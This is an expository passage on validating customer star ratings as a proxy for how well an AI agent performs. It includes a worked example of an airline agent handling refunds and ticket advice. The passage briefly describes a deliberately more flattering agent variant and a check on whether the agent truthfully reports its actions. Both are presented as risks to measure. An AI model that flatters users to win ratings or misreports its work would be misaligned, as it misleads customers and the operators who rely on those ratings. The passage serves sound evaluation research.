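A measure that works for one task can fail for another, even if the model stays the same. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluating generative AI is a social-science measurement problem because it involves abstract concepts whose meaning people dispute. Social scientists distinguish between a concept's broad meaning, the explicit definition they choose, the instrument that measures it and the resulting scores. AI researchers often choose an instrument without first defining the concept explicitly, which makes it hard to tell what the scores mean.

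Wallach and colleagues also say that researchers need to recheck an instrument's validity whenever they use it in a new context. They describe several kinds of evidence. A satisfaction measure should predict related outcomes, such as whether customers later complain (predictive validity), and shouldn't merely track something else, such as the warmth of the replies (discriminant validity). Their position paper doesn't test whether developers who follow this approach make better decisions. But separating the definition from the instrument helps show what can stay the same when the task changes.

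For example, a developer could keep the definition of genuine satisfaction, the wording of the overall rating question, the method of choosing whom to ask and the check on whether the model tells the truth about what it has done the same across settings. Even with the same question, people may not use the scale in the same way when rating help with a spreadsheet and help with a bereavement, which is the problem of measurement invariance again. The relevant facts, the outcome check and the time before follow-up should depend on the task. The table suggests how they might differ.

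| Task | Outcome to check | When to check | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | The code passes tests the model hasn't seen and nobody has had to replace it | After a few weeks | Code that passes only easy tests |
| Advice | The person would still endorse the advice after learning the relevant facts | When the results of the decision are known | Relief at hearing agreement |
| Tutoring | The student can solve new problems without help | After a week, and again at the end of the course | Right answers that the tutor supplied |
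| Companionship | Loneliness and time with friends, compared with people randomly asked to wait | After several months | Long chats and frequent visits |

The formula that turns ratings into predicted benefit should also change with the setting. A one-star improvement might mean a large benefit for code that people can run but very little for advice they can't judge yet. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that the correction for automatic scores depended on the domain, and recommends calibrating them separately for each one. Even within customer service, GAUGE's correction for customers' personalities failed on a personality it hadn't been fitted to.

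### A validation plan for two tasks

Suppose the airline's agent, which already handles refunds, starts advising customers on which ticket to buy. The airline wants to know whether it can use star ratings to choose between versions of the agent for both tasks.

The company first needs an outcome to measure for each task. For refunds, it checks its database to see whether the customer got what she was owed within ten days and whether the agent told her the truth. For tickets, it contacts the customer two weeks after her trip, shows her the other tickets she could have bought and what each would have cost in total, including bags and changes, and asks whether she would make the same choice again. Her answer may depend partly on luck, so a reviewer also judges the advice using only what the agent could have known at the time.

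The airline then randomly assigns customers to the current agent, a proposed update, or a third version that differs from the current one only in being more flattering. If the third version gets higher ratings without better outcomes, the airline will know how much flattery can inflate ratings. Staff check every refund by hand during the trial so that nobody loses money.

Next, the airline chooses conversations at random, including ones that customers abandoned, and asks for a rating at the end of each. It can check refunds for everyone, but it needs customers to answer the follow-up about tickets. With the same standard deviation of 0.45, comparing two versions to within 3 percentage points takes about 1,700 answers for each version. If half of customers reply, the airline has to contact 3,400 for each. It should also phone a random sample of those who don't reply, since they may have had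 worse trips. None of these answers should be used to train the model.

Before seeing the results, the airline decides to trust ratings for a task only if the prediction error, including its margin of error, stays within 5 points. It uses the current agent's results to learn how ratings predict outcomes, then applies that formula to the update. The results might look like this, in percentage points:

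| Task | Improvement predicted from ratings | Actual improvement | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | +4 | +3 | −1 (±1) |
| Ticket advice | +5 | −2 | −7 (±3) |

Ratings pass for refunds but fail for ticket advice, where they would have led the airline to release a worse agent. For ticket advice, the airline should keep using the follow-up survey to choose between versions. An overall average would have hidden this failure, because if 90% of conversations are about refunds, the average error is only −1.6 points. An average for a single task can also hide a failure in one group of customers, so the airline should compare groups too, as *PROXIMA* (2026) does in looking for segments where a proxy fails.

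The 5-point limit suits only large differences. If the airline often chooses between versions that differ by 2 points, it needs a stricter limit and more data. Passing once shows only that ratings worked for one update, so the airline should repeat the comparison for the next few. It should also avoid building a complicated index from these results. Sigerson and colleagues note that learning an index from experiments alone takes at least as many long experiments as the index has components.

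The airline should repeat the full test whenever it changes the model, its tone or what customers see before they rate it, starts training on ratings, or adds a new task or country. In between, it can check 200 conversations per task each month, which gives a margin of about 6 points. With two tasks and a 95% confidence level, it should expect about one false alarm a year, so it should follow any alarm with a larger check before it stops using the ratings. Combining six months of checks narrows the margin to about 2.5 points, enough to reveal a slower drift.

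For ticket advice, even these checks will be out of date. If customers book three months ahead, a survey in April covers advice from January, and the airline may have updated its agent twice since then. The airline can judge ratings of the current version only by whether ratings worked for earlier versions, which is reasonable as long as the updates were of a similar kind.
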